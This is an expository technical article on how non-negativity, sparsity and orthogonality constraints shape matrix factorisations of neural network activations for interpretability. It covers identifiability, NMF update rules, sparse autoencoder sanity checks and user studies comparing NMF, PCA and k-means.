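# Non-negativity, group sparsity and orthogonality as interpretability priors in factorised neural network activations

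## Why a factorisation of activations needs constraints

Non-negativity, group sparsity and orthogonality are restrictions that researchers place on a matrix factorisation to make the result easier for people to interpret. The matrix contains a neural network's activations, the numbers that the neurons in one layer output for each input. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so interpretability researchers look for directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, and try to express each input's activations as a sum of a few of them. Many sets of directions can do this equally well, so the choice of restriction determines which set the factorisation produces. Non-negativity reflects the belief that concepts add up and never cancel. Group sparsity allows several directions that are active together to represent one concept, and orthogonality treats distinct concepts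 as directions at right angles.

### The two factors and how people read them

Let A be the activation matrix, with one column per neuron and one row per input (or per image patch or token, the word fragment that a language model processes). A factorisation approximates it by a product, A ≈ ZD. Each of the k rows d₁, …, dₖ of the dictionary D is an atom, a direction in activation space. The entry zᵢⱼ of the code Z is the weight of atom j in the reconstruction of input i's activations, so row aᵢ of A is approximately zᵢ₁d₁ + zᵢ₂d₂ + … + zᵢₖdₖ.

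In *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) factorised the activations of an image-captioning model to study what it represents when it writes a particular word, such as "dog". They kept the images for which both the model's caption and the reference caption contain the word. For each image, they recorded the activations of a late layer at the position where the model produces the word. These vectors, one per image, are the rows of A (the paper stacks them as columns, so its matrices are transposed relative to the notation here). The factorisation had 20 atoms.

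To interpret each atom, they ranked the images by their coefficients in its column of Z. The top five give a first idea of what the atom responds to. Because the atom lies in the same space as the model's activations, they could also pass it through the model's output layer and list the words it makes most probable. If the images share something a person can name, and the words match it, the atom is a candidate concept. It is only a candidate because a different factorisation of the same matrix would have produced other images and words.

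### Equal reconstruction, different concepts

The usual measure of fit is the squared reconstruction error ‖A − ZD‖², the sum of squared differences between the entries of A and those of ZD. It cannot settle the choice of atoms. Take any invertible k × k matrix M and insert MM⁻¹, which is the identity, between the factors:

ZD = (ZM)(M⁻¹D)

Replacing the code Z with ZM and the dictionary D with M⁻¹D, for any invertible matrix M, changes both factors but leaves their product, and therefore the error, unchanged. Udell, Horn and colleagues (2014), in *Generalized Low Rank Models*, note that under a mild condition on the data matrix A, all best-fitting pairs of factors are related in this way. With 20 atoms, M is a 20 × 20 matrix, so it has 400 entries that can be chosen freely as long as M is invertible.

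A small example shows the damage a rotation can do. Suppose a layer has two neurons, D is the 2 × 2 identity matrix (so each atom is one neuron), and three inputs have the codes (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Rotating the code by 45° gives the new atoms (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71).

| Activations | Code with the original atoms | Code with the rotated atoms |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (1.41, −1.41) |
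| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

The original and rotated factorisations both reconstruct A exactly, but they lead to opposite interpretations. With the original atoms, the third input is a mixture of two concepts and the first is a pure example of one. With the rotated atoms, the third input is the pure example, and the first combines one concept with a negative amount of the other. Requiring non-negative entries rules out the rotated version, but requiring orthogonal atoms does not, because both pairs of atoms are orthogonal.

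Reordering the atoms is harmless, and so is doubling an atom's length while halving its coefficients. A factorisation is identifiable when the data and the constraints determine it up to such reordering and rescaling.

### Penalties and constraints as priors

Bayesian statistics gives a precise sense in which a constraint is a belief about the factors. Suppose that A equals ZD plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and that before seeing any data one assigns probabilities P(Z) and P(D) to the possible codes and dictionaries. Bayes' rule multiplies these priors by the probability of A given the factors. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

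−log P(Z, D | A) = ‖A − ZD‖² / 2σ² − log P(Z) − log P(D) + constant

The most probable factors, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, minimise reconstruction error plus a penalty. *Variational Garrote for Sparse Inverse Problems* (2026) lists the standard correspondences between penalties and priors. Using no penalty corresponds to a flat prior, under which every value is equally plausible. A penalty on squared coefficients corresponds to a Gaussian prior. A penalty on absolute values, known as the lasso or ℓ1 penalty, corresponds to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero.

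In the toy example, the squared coefficients add up to 7 both before and after the rotation, because rotation preserves length. The absolute values add up to 5 before the rotation and 5.66 after it, and no rotation brings them below 5. An ℓ1 penalty therefore selects the original atoms, while a squared penalty is the same for both versions. Udell and colleagues state the general rule: changing the factors by M remains possible whenever it leaves the penalties unchanged. Squared penalties on both factors rule out stretching and shearing but allow every rotation, which leaves 190 free angles for 20 atoms. A prior therefore helps only if its penalty differs between solutions that fit equally well.

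A hard constraint is the extreme case of a penalty, zero inside the allowed set and infinite outside it, so the prior gives probability zero to everything excluded. No amount of evidence in A can outweigh that prior, whereas enough evidence can outweigh the prior from a soft penalty. If the network does represent something with a negative coefficient, a non-negative code will never contain that coefficient, and the method will approximate those activations as closely as the other atoms allow.

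A constraint can lead to the right answer even when the prior that the Bayesian reading assigns to it is false. Starck, Donoho and colleagues (2013) argued this in *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective*, replying to cosmologists who had rejected ℓ1 methods for maps of the cosmic microwave background because the background is Gaussian and does not fit a Laplace prior. They answered that a penalised estimate need not follow the distribution that the penalty suggests. Their best example is compressed sensing, the recovery of a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. ℓ1 minimisation can exactly recover a signal whose entries are mostly zero, although a Laplace distribution almost never produces an exact zero. A criticism of a constraint therefore has to show that it leads to the wrong atoms, not just that the belief behind it is literally false.

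### Four methods, one problem

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main methods for extracting concepts from image classifiers all minimise ‖A − ZD‖² and differ in what they allow Z and D to be. In the notation used here:

| Method | Constraint | Belief about concepts |
|---|---|---|
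| k-means clustering | Each row of Z has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | Each input contains exactly one |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | DDᵀ = I | They are orthogonal, and mix with either sign |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | Z ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0 | They add and never cancel |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Z = ψ(A) for a neural network ψ, with few non-zero coefficients | Few are present at a time, and one pass of ψ can detect them |

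In k-means the atoms are cluster centres. PCA picks directions in order of how much the data vary along them. On the toy matrix (without subtracting the column means), it returns a third pair, different from the two above and about 17° away from the neurons. The sparse autoencoder is the most flexible of these methods, and the same paper's appendix notes that its general form includes PCA and k-means. This flexibility is also a risk because, as *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) points out, an autoencoder without constraints learns to copy its input, so it reconstructs the activations perfectly without explaining them.

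The constraints also interact. Udell and colleagues consider a code that is non-negative and has orthogonal columns. Non-negative columns are orthogonal only if no two are positive in the same row, so each input can use at most one atom. Combining these two seemingly mild assumptions about concepts therefore turns a method for finding mixtures into a method for clustering inputs.

Fel and colleagues compared three of the methods on the next-to-last layer of three image classifiers, using ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On the ResNet50 classifier, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. They then ran each method on different subsets of the images and measured how far the atoms moved. PCA scored 0.38, NMF 0.14 and k-means 0.08, where lower is more stable. Someone choosing by reconstruction error alone would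 pick PCA, which beat NMF by only 0.03 and produced the least reproducible concepts of the three. However, stability doesn't show that the atoms are correct, because a strong constraint can return the same wrong atoms every time.

### Superposition and overcomplete dictionaries

PCA can return no more atoms than the layer has neurons, and there is reason to think that this is too few. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more properties, usually called features, than they have dimensions. A space can hold only as many mutually orthogonal directions as it has dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example with one neuron and two independent on-off features. The neuron outputs the first feature minus the second, so a positive value signals the first and a negative value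 the second. The scheme fails only when both features are on, because the output is then zero. If each feature is on in 5% of inputs, a decoder that treats the two signs separately recovers about 95% of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder can never recover more than half.

To capture features in superposition, a dictionary must be overcomplete, meaning it has more atoms than dimensions. This creates a second ambiguity, because an input can have more than one code even when the dictionary is fixed. Suppose we add a third atom, (0.71, 0.71), to the two in the toy example. The input (1, 1) can then be coded as (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1.41), or anything between them. Non-negativity permits all of these, while sparsity selects (0, 0, 1.41) because it uses only one atom. Whether that choice is right depends on whether the network treats the combination as a separate concept, which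 cannot be determined from A.

### Yardsticks

Because fit does not determine which factorisation to choose, researchers turn to other evidence. Shi and colleagues warn that a result supporting one kind of claim about a feature often does not establish the others. For instance, a decoder may recover a feature's value accurately even though the direction that carries it has not been identified.

Reconstruction is the easiest test. It can show that the atoms miss something in A, but a good score is little evidence that they are the right ones. A more direct test is to generate artificial activations from a known dictionary and count how many of its directions the method recovers. Shi and colleagues describe such an experiment from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), which used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. When all features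 fired equally often, two kinds of sparse autoencoder, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, explained about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a close match among the learned atoms. A third kind, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. TopK fixes the number of active atoms for every input, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch, so a seemingly minor change in the constraint greatly affected recovery. TopK's advantage did not fully carry over to features with very unequal frequencies, where recovery ranged from 7 to 43% across the kinds tested. Results from planted factors depend on how the artificial data are built, and nobody knows how closely real activations resemble those data.

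Description length is the number of bits needed to transmit the dictionary, the codes and the remaining error. It includes the complexity that reconstruction error ignores, so a method cannot score better merely by adding atoms or using more of them per input. But the count depends on the coding scheme, which is a prior in another form, because the ideal length of a message is the negative logarithm of its probability, the same quantity as the penalty above. A short description shows that the atoms compress the activations well, although the network may still compute with something else.

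In human tests, people look at the inputs on which an atom is strongest and try to say what they share, or to predict where else it will be active. Language models now often do this instead. These tests directly assess whether an atom is legible, but an autoencoder can produce legible atoms without being fully trained. Korznikov and colleagues built baselines in which part of the autoencoder stayed at or near its random starting values while the rest trained normally. These scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for full training. Automatic substitutes for human judgement can fail even more badly. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one on photographs that people had already labelled with concepts. One established metric hardly changed between the two, and another rated the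 untrained autoencoder higher. Scores that matched atoms to the human labels did drop sharply for the untrained autoencoder, as they should.

Steering means adding or removing an atom's direction inside the running network and observing how the output changes. It is the only one of these tests that involves the network's own computation, and a clear effect is good evidence that the direction matters. It is weaker evidence that the atom is the right unit, because any direction that overlaps with the right one will also change the output. On one benchmark of causal editing, Korznikov and colleagues' partly random baselines scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoders 0.72, although Shi and colleagues note that only one of the layers tested was informative, as every score at the others was near 0.5. In a more demanding test, the small language model GPT-2 has to work out which person a sentence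 refers to, and the experimenter may edit only a few atoms to change its answer. Dictionaries frozen at random values did markedly worse on this test than trained ones.

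## How non-negativity produces parts, and when it fails to

The usual argument for non-negativity makes four claims:

1. A concept is present in an input to some degree, or it is absent, so its coefficient is positive or zero.
2. The contributions of different concepts add up and cannot cancel.
3. Because nothing cancels, the factors become sparse and part-like. Each atom covers a small piece of the input, and each input uses few atoms.
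4. People find such factors easier to read.

The claim that coefficients are never negative excludes concepts with two opposite poles, such as hot and cold. Algebra and a few small examples can largely test the claims about cancellation and sparsity, but only experiments with people can show whether sparse factors are easier to read.

Ruling out cancellation requires both factors to be non-negative. If only the code is, the atoms (1, −1) and (0, 1) can still add up to (1, 0), with the values for the second neuron cancelling. Once the dictionary is non-negative too, no term in a sum can exceed the total. For an exact fit, this means that

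zᵢⱼ dⱼₚ ≤ aᵢₚ

for every input i, atom j and neuron p. Where a neuron is silent (aᵢₚ = 0), each atom must either have no weight on that neuron or be absent from that input. In images, the neurons are pixels. An atom that covers a large area can then appear only in images where the whole area is bright, while a small atom fits many more images. This is the main reason to expect parts.

Real data do not always add up in this way. Word counts do, because a passage on a second topic only adds words to a document. Photographs add up only roughly, since a dark beard, for example, hides the bright skin beneath it. A non-negative method can represent this only by using less of the atoms that brighten the chin.

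### Where the zeros come from

If coefficients can be negative, the atoms d₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) represent the activation a = (1, 0) exactly with a code of about (2.86, −2.14). The first atom contributes (2.29, 1.71) and the second removes (1.29, 1.71), leaving (1, 0). On a literal reading of this code, the input contains almost three units of one concept minus two of another, although the activation has length 1. With non-negative coefficients, the best code is (0.8, 0). It reconstructs (0.64, 0.48), which is 0.6 away from the activation, so the simpler reading is considerably less accurate.

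The optimality conditions explain why the second coefficient is exactly zero and not merely small. Let r = a − zD be the residual. A small increase in zⱼ changes the squared error at the rate −2 r·dⱼ. At the best non-negative code, each coefficient is therefore in one of two situations:

- zⱼ > 0 and r·dⱼ = 0, so a small change in either direction brings no gain.
- zⱼ = 0 and r·dⱼ ≤ 0, so an increase brings no gain, and a decrease would violate the constraint.

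Here r = (0.36, −0.48). Its dot product is 0 with d₁ and −0.168 with d₂. The error would keep falling if z₂ could become negative, but the non-negativity constraint stops z₂ at 0.

The second coefficient stays at 0 for every activation (1, t) with t between 0 and 0.75. *Neural Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Hierarchical Multilayer Topic Modeling* (Will, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result for linearly independent atoms. For almost every pair of dictionary and input, a small change to either leaves the set of active atoms unchanged, so the inactive coefficients stay at zero. The dictionary acquires zeros in the same way, because with Z fixed, each column of D is the solution to a problem of the same form.

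Non-negativity does not guarantee sparsity. The activation (1, 1) lies between the two atoms, and its exact code, (0.71, 0.71), is already non-negative, so the constraint changes nothing. A coefficient reaches zero only when the input lies on the edge of the region that positive combinations of the atoms can reach, or outside it. The code's sparsity therefore depends on where the atoms lie relative to the data. Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*, describes the sparseness of NMF as something of a side effect that the user cannot control.

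### The multiplicative update rule

De Handschutter, Gillis and Siebert (2020) note in *Deep Matrix Factorizations* that finding the code Z and the dictionary D together is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. With either factor fixed, finding the other is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global one. Algorithms therefore usually alternate between updating Z and updating D.

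Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, gave a rule that needs only two lines:

zᵢⱼ ← zᵢⱼ · (ADᵀ)ᵢⱼ / (ZDDᵀ)ᵢⱼ

dⱼₚ ← dⱼₚ · (ZᵀA)ⱼₚ / (ZᵀZD)ⱼₚ

In the first line, the numerator is the overlap of atom j with input i, and the denominator is the atom's overlap with the current reconstruction of that input. The coefficient grows if the reconstruction contains too little of the atom's direction, because the ratio is then above 1, and shrinks if it contains too much. All the matrices are non-negative, so the ratio is too, and a coefficient that starts positive cannot become negative.

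The rule is a form of gradient descent. An ordinary gradient step on half the squared error replaces zᵢⱼ with zᵢⱼ − η[(ZDDᵀ)ᵢⱼ − (ADᵀ)ᵢⱼ], which can overshoot zero. Setting the step size η to zᵢⱼ / (ZDDᵀ)ᵢⱼ makes the first two terms cancel and leaves the multiplicative rule. These steps are not small, but Lee and Seung proved that they never increase the error. They constructed a quadratic function that equals the error at the current code and is at least as large everywhere else. The update moves to the minimum of that function, where the true error cannot be higher than before. The proof does not show that the atoms are unique, and different starting values can still lead to different ones.

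In the example above, with the two atoms fixed, the rule takes the starting code (1, 1) to (0.41, 0.31) and then to (0.47, 0.26). As the code approaches (0.8, 0), each step multiplies the second coefficient by about 0.78, so that coefficient tends to zero but never reaches it. An entry that starts at zero stays there, so the starting values have to be positive.

### Faces and encyclopedia articles

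The best-known evidence that non-negativity yields parts comes from *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* (Lee and Seung, 1999). Lee and Seung factorised a matrix of 2,429 frontal photographs of faces, aligned by hand and reduced to 19 × 19 pixels. They used 49 atoms and applied NMF, PCA and vector quantisation separately. Vector quantisation represents each face by a single atom, as k-means does.

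Vector quantisation returned prototypes of whole faces. PCA returned "eigenfaces", some of which resemble distorted whole faces. Many have no obvious visual meaning, because PCA rebuilds each face from all of them, with positive and negative contributions that cancel in complicated ways. NMF returned localised atoms, which included several versions of mouths, noses and other parts in different positions or shapes. It rebuilt each face from only some of these atoms.

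A second experiment covered 30,991 encyclopedia articles, each represented by how often it used each of 15,276 words. With 200 atoms, NMF grouped related words. The word "lead" had a high weight in two atoms, once alongside "metal" and "copper" and once alongside "person" and "rules". NMF represented the article on the United States Constitution by combining an atom about courts with one about presidents and Congress.

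PCA and vector quantisation differ from NMF in more than the signs they allow, so comparing them with NMF does not isolate the effect of non-negativity. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent components, helps separate the effects. Lee and Seung point out that one version of ICA also finds atoms that cover only part of the face, but it needs all of them, in cancelling combinations, to build each face. Local atoms therefore don't require non-negativity, but the sparse additive code was specific to NMF.

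The preparation of the photographs may also have contributed. Lee and Seung scaled each image to a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25, then clipped the values to between 0 and 1. Every pixel more than one standard deviation darker than its image's average became exactly 0, and each such zero excludes any atom that would brighten that pixel. It is unclear how much this step contributed, but Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, also obtained facial parts from a different set of 13,232 larger images, again with 49 atoms. Lee and Seung did not expect the method to find parts in every collection, and said it would probably fail on objects photographed from very different viewpoints.

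### When only one set of parts fits

Even when the parts are recognisable, many other sets of atoms may fit the data equally well. The non-negative combinations of the atoms form a cone with its tip at the origin. With two neurons, this cone is the wedge between two rays. Every activation lies inside the cone because the code is non-negative, and the cone lies inside the orthant, the region where no coordinate is negative, because the atoms are non-negative. An exact NMF therefore corresponds to a cone with k edges that contains the data and lies inside the orthant, and it is unique only if there is exactly one such cone.

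The inputs (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1) have infinitely many exact non-negative factorisations. The table shows two of them.

| Activations | Code with atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Code with atoms (2, 1) and (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.33, 0.33) |

If the atoms are the coordinate axes, every input is a mixture of two small parts. If they are (2, 1) and (1, 2), the first two inputs are pure examples of two concepts that each involve both neurons. Any pair of atoms (1, s) and (t, 1) with s and t between 0 and 0.5 fits just as well. In the earlier example with inputs (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the atoms must lie on the axes because two of the inputs do. Adding only the input (1, 0) to the table would fix one atom but not the other. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) studies cases like this,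 where the data determine only some of the atoms.

Donoho and Stodden (2003), in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, showed that the problem is general. If every entry of A exceeds some positive number, one can narrow the orthant slightly towards its diagonal and still enclose all the data, so many factorisations fit. Converting the data to proportions does not remove this ambiguity. *Nonnegative matrix factorizations and related compositional models* (2025) proves that NMF is unique exactly when three related models of proportions are unique, including a standard topic model for text.

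Donoho and Stodden also gave conditions under which NMF must recover the true parts. They considered images built from several parts, each of which can take several positions:

- Each image is a non-negative sum of parts in particular positions.
- Every part in every position has a pixel that nothing else lights up. This is separability.
- The collection contains every combination of positions.

Donoho and Stodden tested the theory on 256 drawings of a swimmer with four limbs, each in one of four positions. Lee and Seung's algorithm found all 16 limb positions, but several atoms also contained faint copies of the torso. The torso violates the theory's conditions because it appears in every drawing. Each drawing contains exactly four limbs, so adding a quarter of the torso to all 16 atoms gives the same images as adding the whole torso to the four positions of one arm, and the data can't determine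 which atoms the torso belongs in.

Later authors also use "separability" for a condition on the code, that every atom has a pure input in which it occurs alone. In satellite images, such an input is a pixel that shows a single material. *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering* (2026) shows that if both versions hold, one can tell from the zeros of A. One can then find k inputs and k neurons such that each of these inputs activates exactly one of these neurons, and no two activate the same one. The activations of those k inputs are the atoms, up to scale, and the columns of A for those k neurons give the code, so the factors can be recovered without optimisation.

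Most data sets do not satisfy separability in both factors, as *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* notes. Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami (2014), in *Non-Negative matrix factorization revisited*, found a weaker requirement, which later papers call the sufficiently scattered condition. It uses a round cone inside the k-dimensional orthant:

C = {x ≥ 0 : x₁ + … + xₖ ≥ √(k − 1) ‖x‖}

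With three atoms, C is a circular cone around the direction (1, 1, 1), and it touches the three sides of the orthant along (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The code is sufficiently scattered if non-negative combinations of its rows cover all of C and no rotated copy of the orthant also contains those rows. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) states the resulting theorem that the exact factorisation is unique up to reordering and rescaling if the rows of Z and the columns of D are both sufficiently scattered and k equals the rank of A.

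This condition does not require pure inputs. With three atoms, six codes that mix each pair in proportions 3:1 and 1:3 satisfy it. With two atoms, however, C fills the orthant and the condition reduces to separability, so it does not help with the example in the table.

Fu and colleagues stress that plain NMF can be unique only if both true factors contain some zeros. In their simulations with ten atoms, the mean squared error of the recovered code was 0.0005 when both factors had about 35% zeros, but 0.041 when the atoms had none. An atom without zeros involves every neuron, as a concept spread over a whole layer would, so plain NMF is least reliable where concepts are not part-like.

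One remedy is to choose the cone with the smallest volume that contains the data. This requires only the code to be sufficiently scattered, so the atoms can be dense. In the same simulation, a version of this method recovered the code almost perfectly in both cases, although it took about 9 seconds, compared with 0.3 for plain NMF. *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) gets the same guarantee for noiseless data by spreading the codes as widely as possible. However, volume minimisation makes its own assumption. In the table, it selects (2, 1) and (1, 2), which is correct only if the first two inputs are pure examples rather than mixtures.

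Fu and colleagues also illustrate how ambiguity can make results harder to interpret, by comparing the five topics that two methods found in 1,683 news articles. Latent Dirichlet allocation, a classic topic model with no known uniqueness guarantee, scattered words about the 1998 White House scandal across several topics. A method designed to have such a guarantee found five topics that corresponded to clearly separate news stories. The methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that the lack of a guarantee caused the scattering.

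These theorems are hard to apply to a neural network for two reasons. First, except when A has the diagonal pattern of zeros, the conditions concern the unknown true factors, and Huang and colleagues proved that checking their condition is NP-complete even for a given factor. Second, the theorems assume that ZD equals A exactly, whereas NMF only approximates the activations of real networks. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) addresses noise by requiring the codes to cover a somewhat wider cone than C.

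### Whole objects and the sparseness constraint

Hoyer found that NMF reproduced the parts of faces on well-aligned photographs like those Lee and Seung had used, but produced whole-face atoms on the ORL face database. Earlier researchers had attributed the difference mainly to the ORL photographs being less carefully aligned. The conditions above suggest why alignment matters. If noses appear in different places, a pixel that belongs to the nose in one photograph belongs to a cheek in another, so no pixel identifies the nose. A dictionary of parts would need a separate atom for every position, and with a limited number of atoms, blurred whole faces can fit better. NMF can also merge parts that always occur together in the same proportions, because one atom can represent them all without loss of fit.

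Hoyer's remedy was to set the degree of sparseness directly. For a vector x with n entries, he defined

sparseness(x) = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √Σxᵢ²) / (√n − 1)

This sparseness measure equals 1 when a single entry is non-zero and 0 when all entries have the same size. The user can fix its value for the atoms, the columns of the code, or both. A low value for the atoms makes each atom cover much of the input, and a high value for the code makes each atom appear in few inputs. After each gradient step, the algorithm replaces each constrained vector with the nearest non-negative vector that has the required sparseness.

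The two exact factorisations of (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1) show what such a constraint can settle:

| Atoms | Sparseness of each atom | Sparseness of each column of the code |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 0.14 |
| (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 0.18 | 0.64 |

Requiring sparse atoms selects the axes, while requiring a sparse code selects the other pair. Sparsity therefore resolves the ambiguity, but the solution depends on which factor the experimenter makes sparse.

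The same thing happened with the faces. On the well-aligned photographs, fixing the sparseness of the atoms at 0.8 gave parts much like those of ordinary NMF. Fixing the sparseness of the code at 0.8 instead gave whole faces, similar to those from vector quantisation. Lowering the sparseness of the atoms to 0.2 also gave whole faces. On the ORL photographs, raising the sparseness of the atoms changed them from whole faces to parts. That result is weak evidence that those photographs consist of parts, because the constraint forces the atoms to have few non-zero pixels.

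Hoyer's experiment on patches of natural scenes is more convincing. He split each patch into one channel for brighter-than-average contrast and one for darker, so that all values were non-negative. Ordinary NMF represented the patches with circular blobs. When he fixed the sparseness of the code at 0.85 and left the sparseness of the atoms unconstrained, the atoms became oriented edges and lines, like the features that cells in the early visual system respond to. The constraint does not involve orientation, so this structure must have come from the images.

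Hoyer concluded that no general rule can determine which factor should be sparse. His example is a doctor who factorises patients' symptoms to find diseases. Most diseases affect few patients, so the code should be sparse. But a single disease can cause many symptoms, so its atom should not be sparse.

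## Non-negative factorisation of image and text classifiers

Early deep image classifiers were well suited to NMF because most were convolutional networks whose layers ended in a rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(x, 0), which turns negative numbers into zero. The activation matrix A of such a layer has no negative entries, so researchers could factorise it into a non-negative code Z and dictionary D without altering the network. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* points out that PCA, by contrast, can reconstruct activations with negative entries, which the layer cannot output.

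This makes NMF convenient, but it doesn't show that the network's concepts only add. The next layer's weights can have either sign, so that layer can subtract one neuron's output from another's, and the network may use the difference.

### From feature maps to heatmaps

Two groups published factorisations of this kind in 2018. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues included one in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an interface for inspecting what a network computes from a given image. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) describes that work as offering several ways to group a layer's activations. With NMF, each atom is a weighted group of neurons.

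Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, set out the procedure that later work built on:

1. Run n images through the network and record the output of one convolutional layer. For each image this is a feature map, a grid of h × w positions with c numbers at each. Each of the c channels is one neuron applied at every position.
2. Flatten the feature maps so that each position becomes a row of A. Ten images with a 14 × 14 grid and 512 channels give a matrix of 1,960 rows and 512 columns.
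3. Factorise A with k atoms. Each atom is a combination of channels, and each row of Z gives the amount of every atom at one position in one image.
4. Reshape each column of Z into n grids of h × w and enlarge them to the size of the images. The result is a heatmap of where each atom occurs.

The factorisation does not use spatial location, since shuffling the rows of A only shuffles the rows of Z. If a heatmap covers an animal's head and little else, it must be because the activations there are similar. Heatmaps would be somewhat smooth anyway, because neighbouring positions respond to overlapping patches of the image.

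To code a new image, one keeps D fixed and solves a non-negative least squares problem at each position, finding the non-negative z that minimises ‖a − zD‖². A concept's score depends on which other concepts are in the dictionary, not only on its atom's overlap with the activation. In the previous section's two-atom example, the second atom has a dot product of 0.6 with the activation (1, 0), but its coefficient is 0.

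Collins and colleagues tried the procedure on VGG-19, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. On pictures of a gymnast, the factorisation with one atom covered most of her body. With two atoms it separated her midsection from her limbs, with three it separated her arms from her legs, and with four it also picked out the beam. The method also matched parts of pyramids and the Taj Mahal across photographs, although neither is an ImageNet class.

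Collins and colleagues scored the heatmaps against hand-drawn outlines by intersection over union, the area both cover divided by the area either covers. With four atoms on a set of elephant photographs, the atom covering torso, back and head scored 58%, but those for the head, torso and legs scored only 36%, 20% and 16%. The coarse grid explains some of these low scores. On a benchmark of 20 object classes, boxes drawn around a single atom's heatmap located the object 42.9% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the best earlier method. They did not run PCA or k-means on the same activations, so their results show that the network distinguishes parts of objects but not that finding them requires non-negativity.

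### Choosing the number of atoms

The user has to choose k, and the choice changes the concepts. Adding a component to PCA leaves the existing directions unchanged, whereas NMF, as Zhang and colleagues note, finds a new set each time. On the gymnast photographs, the new atoms happened to subdivide the old ones, but NMF does not guarantee this.

The number of atoms, k, is better treated as a level of detail than as a quantity with a correct value. On VGG-19, three to five atoms best matched the hand-drawn part annotations, but this optimum partly reflects how finely people had drawn the parts. With three atoms on photographs of motorbikes, two divided the wheels into top and bottom, which the annotations did not distinguish. With four, one atom located people, who appear in 60% of those images.

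*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) lets the user choose the level of detail separately for each concept. It factorises a late layer, and the user can then split any atom that remains unclear. To split an atom, CRAFT takes the 10% of inputs with the highest coefficients for it and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. It uses an earlier layer because a classifier gradually merges everything belonging to a class, so distinctions lost near the output may still exist earlier.

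The rows of A also differ. CRAFT cuts each image into random crops and averages the activations of each crop over all positions, so each row describes one crop. Fel and colleagues argue that factorising individual positions would treat grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. It is not clear why this would happen, since the flattened matrix contains no record of position. Averaging also removes zeros that help make an NMF unique, because a channel's average is zero only if the channel is zero everywhere in the crop.

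Fel and colleagues tested the splitting on 36 people who work in machine learning and 37 who do not. Each participant saw five crops from one class and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept from the others. Splitting raised accuracy from 70 to 75% among the experts, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.18), and from 61 to 67% among the others (p = 0.043). In a second test, participants saw a crop and decided whether it fitted better with the original concept or with the narrower one. Both groups chose the narrower one about 75% of the time. That preference is clear, but a narrower group of images usually looks more alike, whether or not the network represents it as a unit.

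### NMF against PCA and k-means

The most direct evidence about non-negativity comes from studies that change only the factorisation. Zhang and colleagues did this for Invertible Concept-based Explanations (ICE), which uses the flattening procedure of Collins and colleagues. They designed ICE to improve on Automated Concept-based Explanations (ACE), an earlier method by Ghorbani and colleagues that segments images and clusters the segments with k-means.

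The study assigned each of 157 people recruited online to one of three factorisations and one of three combinations of network and data. In each of 15 trials, participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and picked the matching concept from five candidates. The candidates came from the same class, and each was illustrated by example images. Guessing would give 20% accuracy, and the analysis excluded anyone who scored below that.

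| Network and images | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, bird species | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF beat PCA in all three cases (p < 0.001) but beat k-means significantly only on Inception-V3 (p = 0.019), so the evidence for NMF over PCA is much stronger than the evidence for NMF over k-means. PCA may have done worse partly because participants saw only the highest-scoring images, which show the positive end of a PCA direction but not the negative end.

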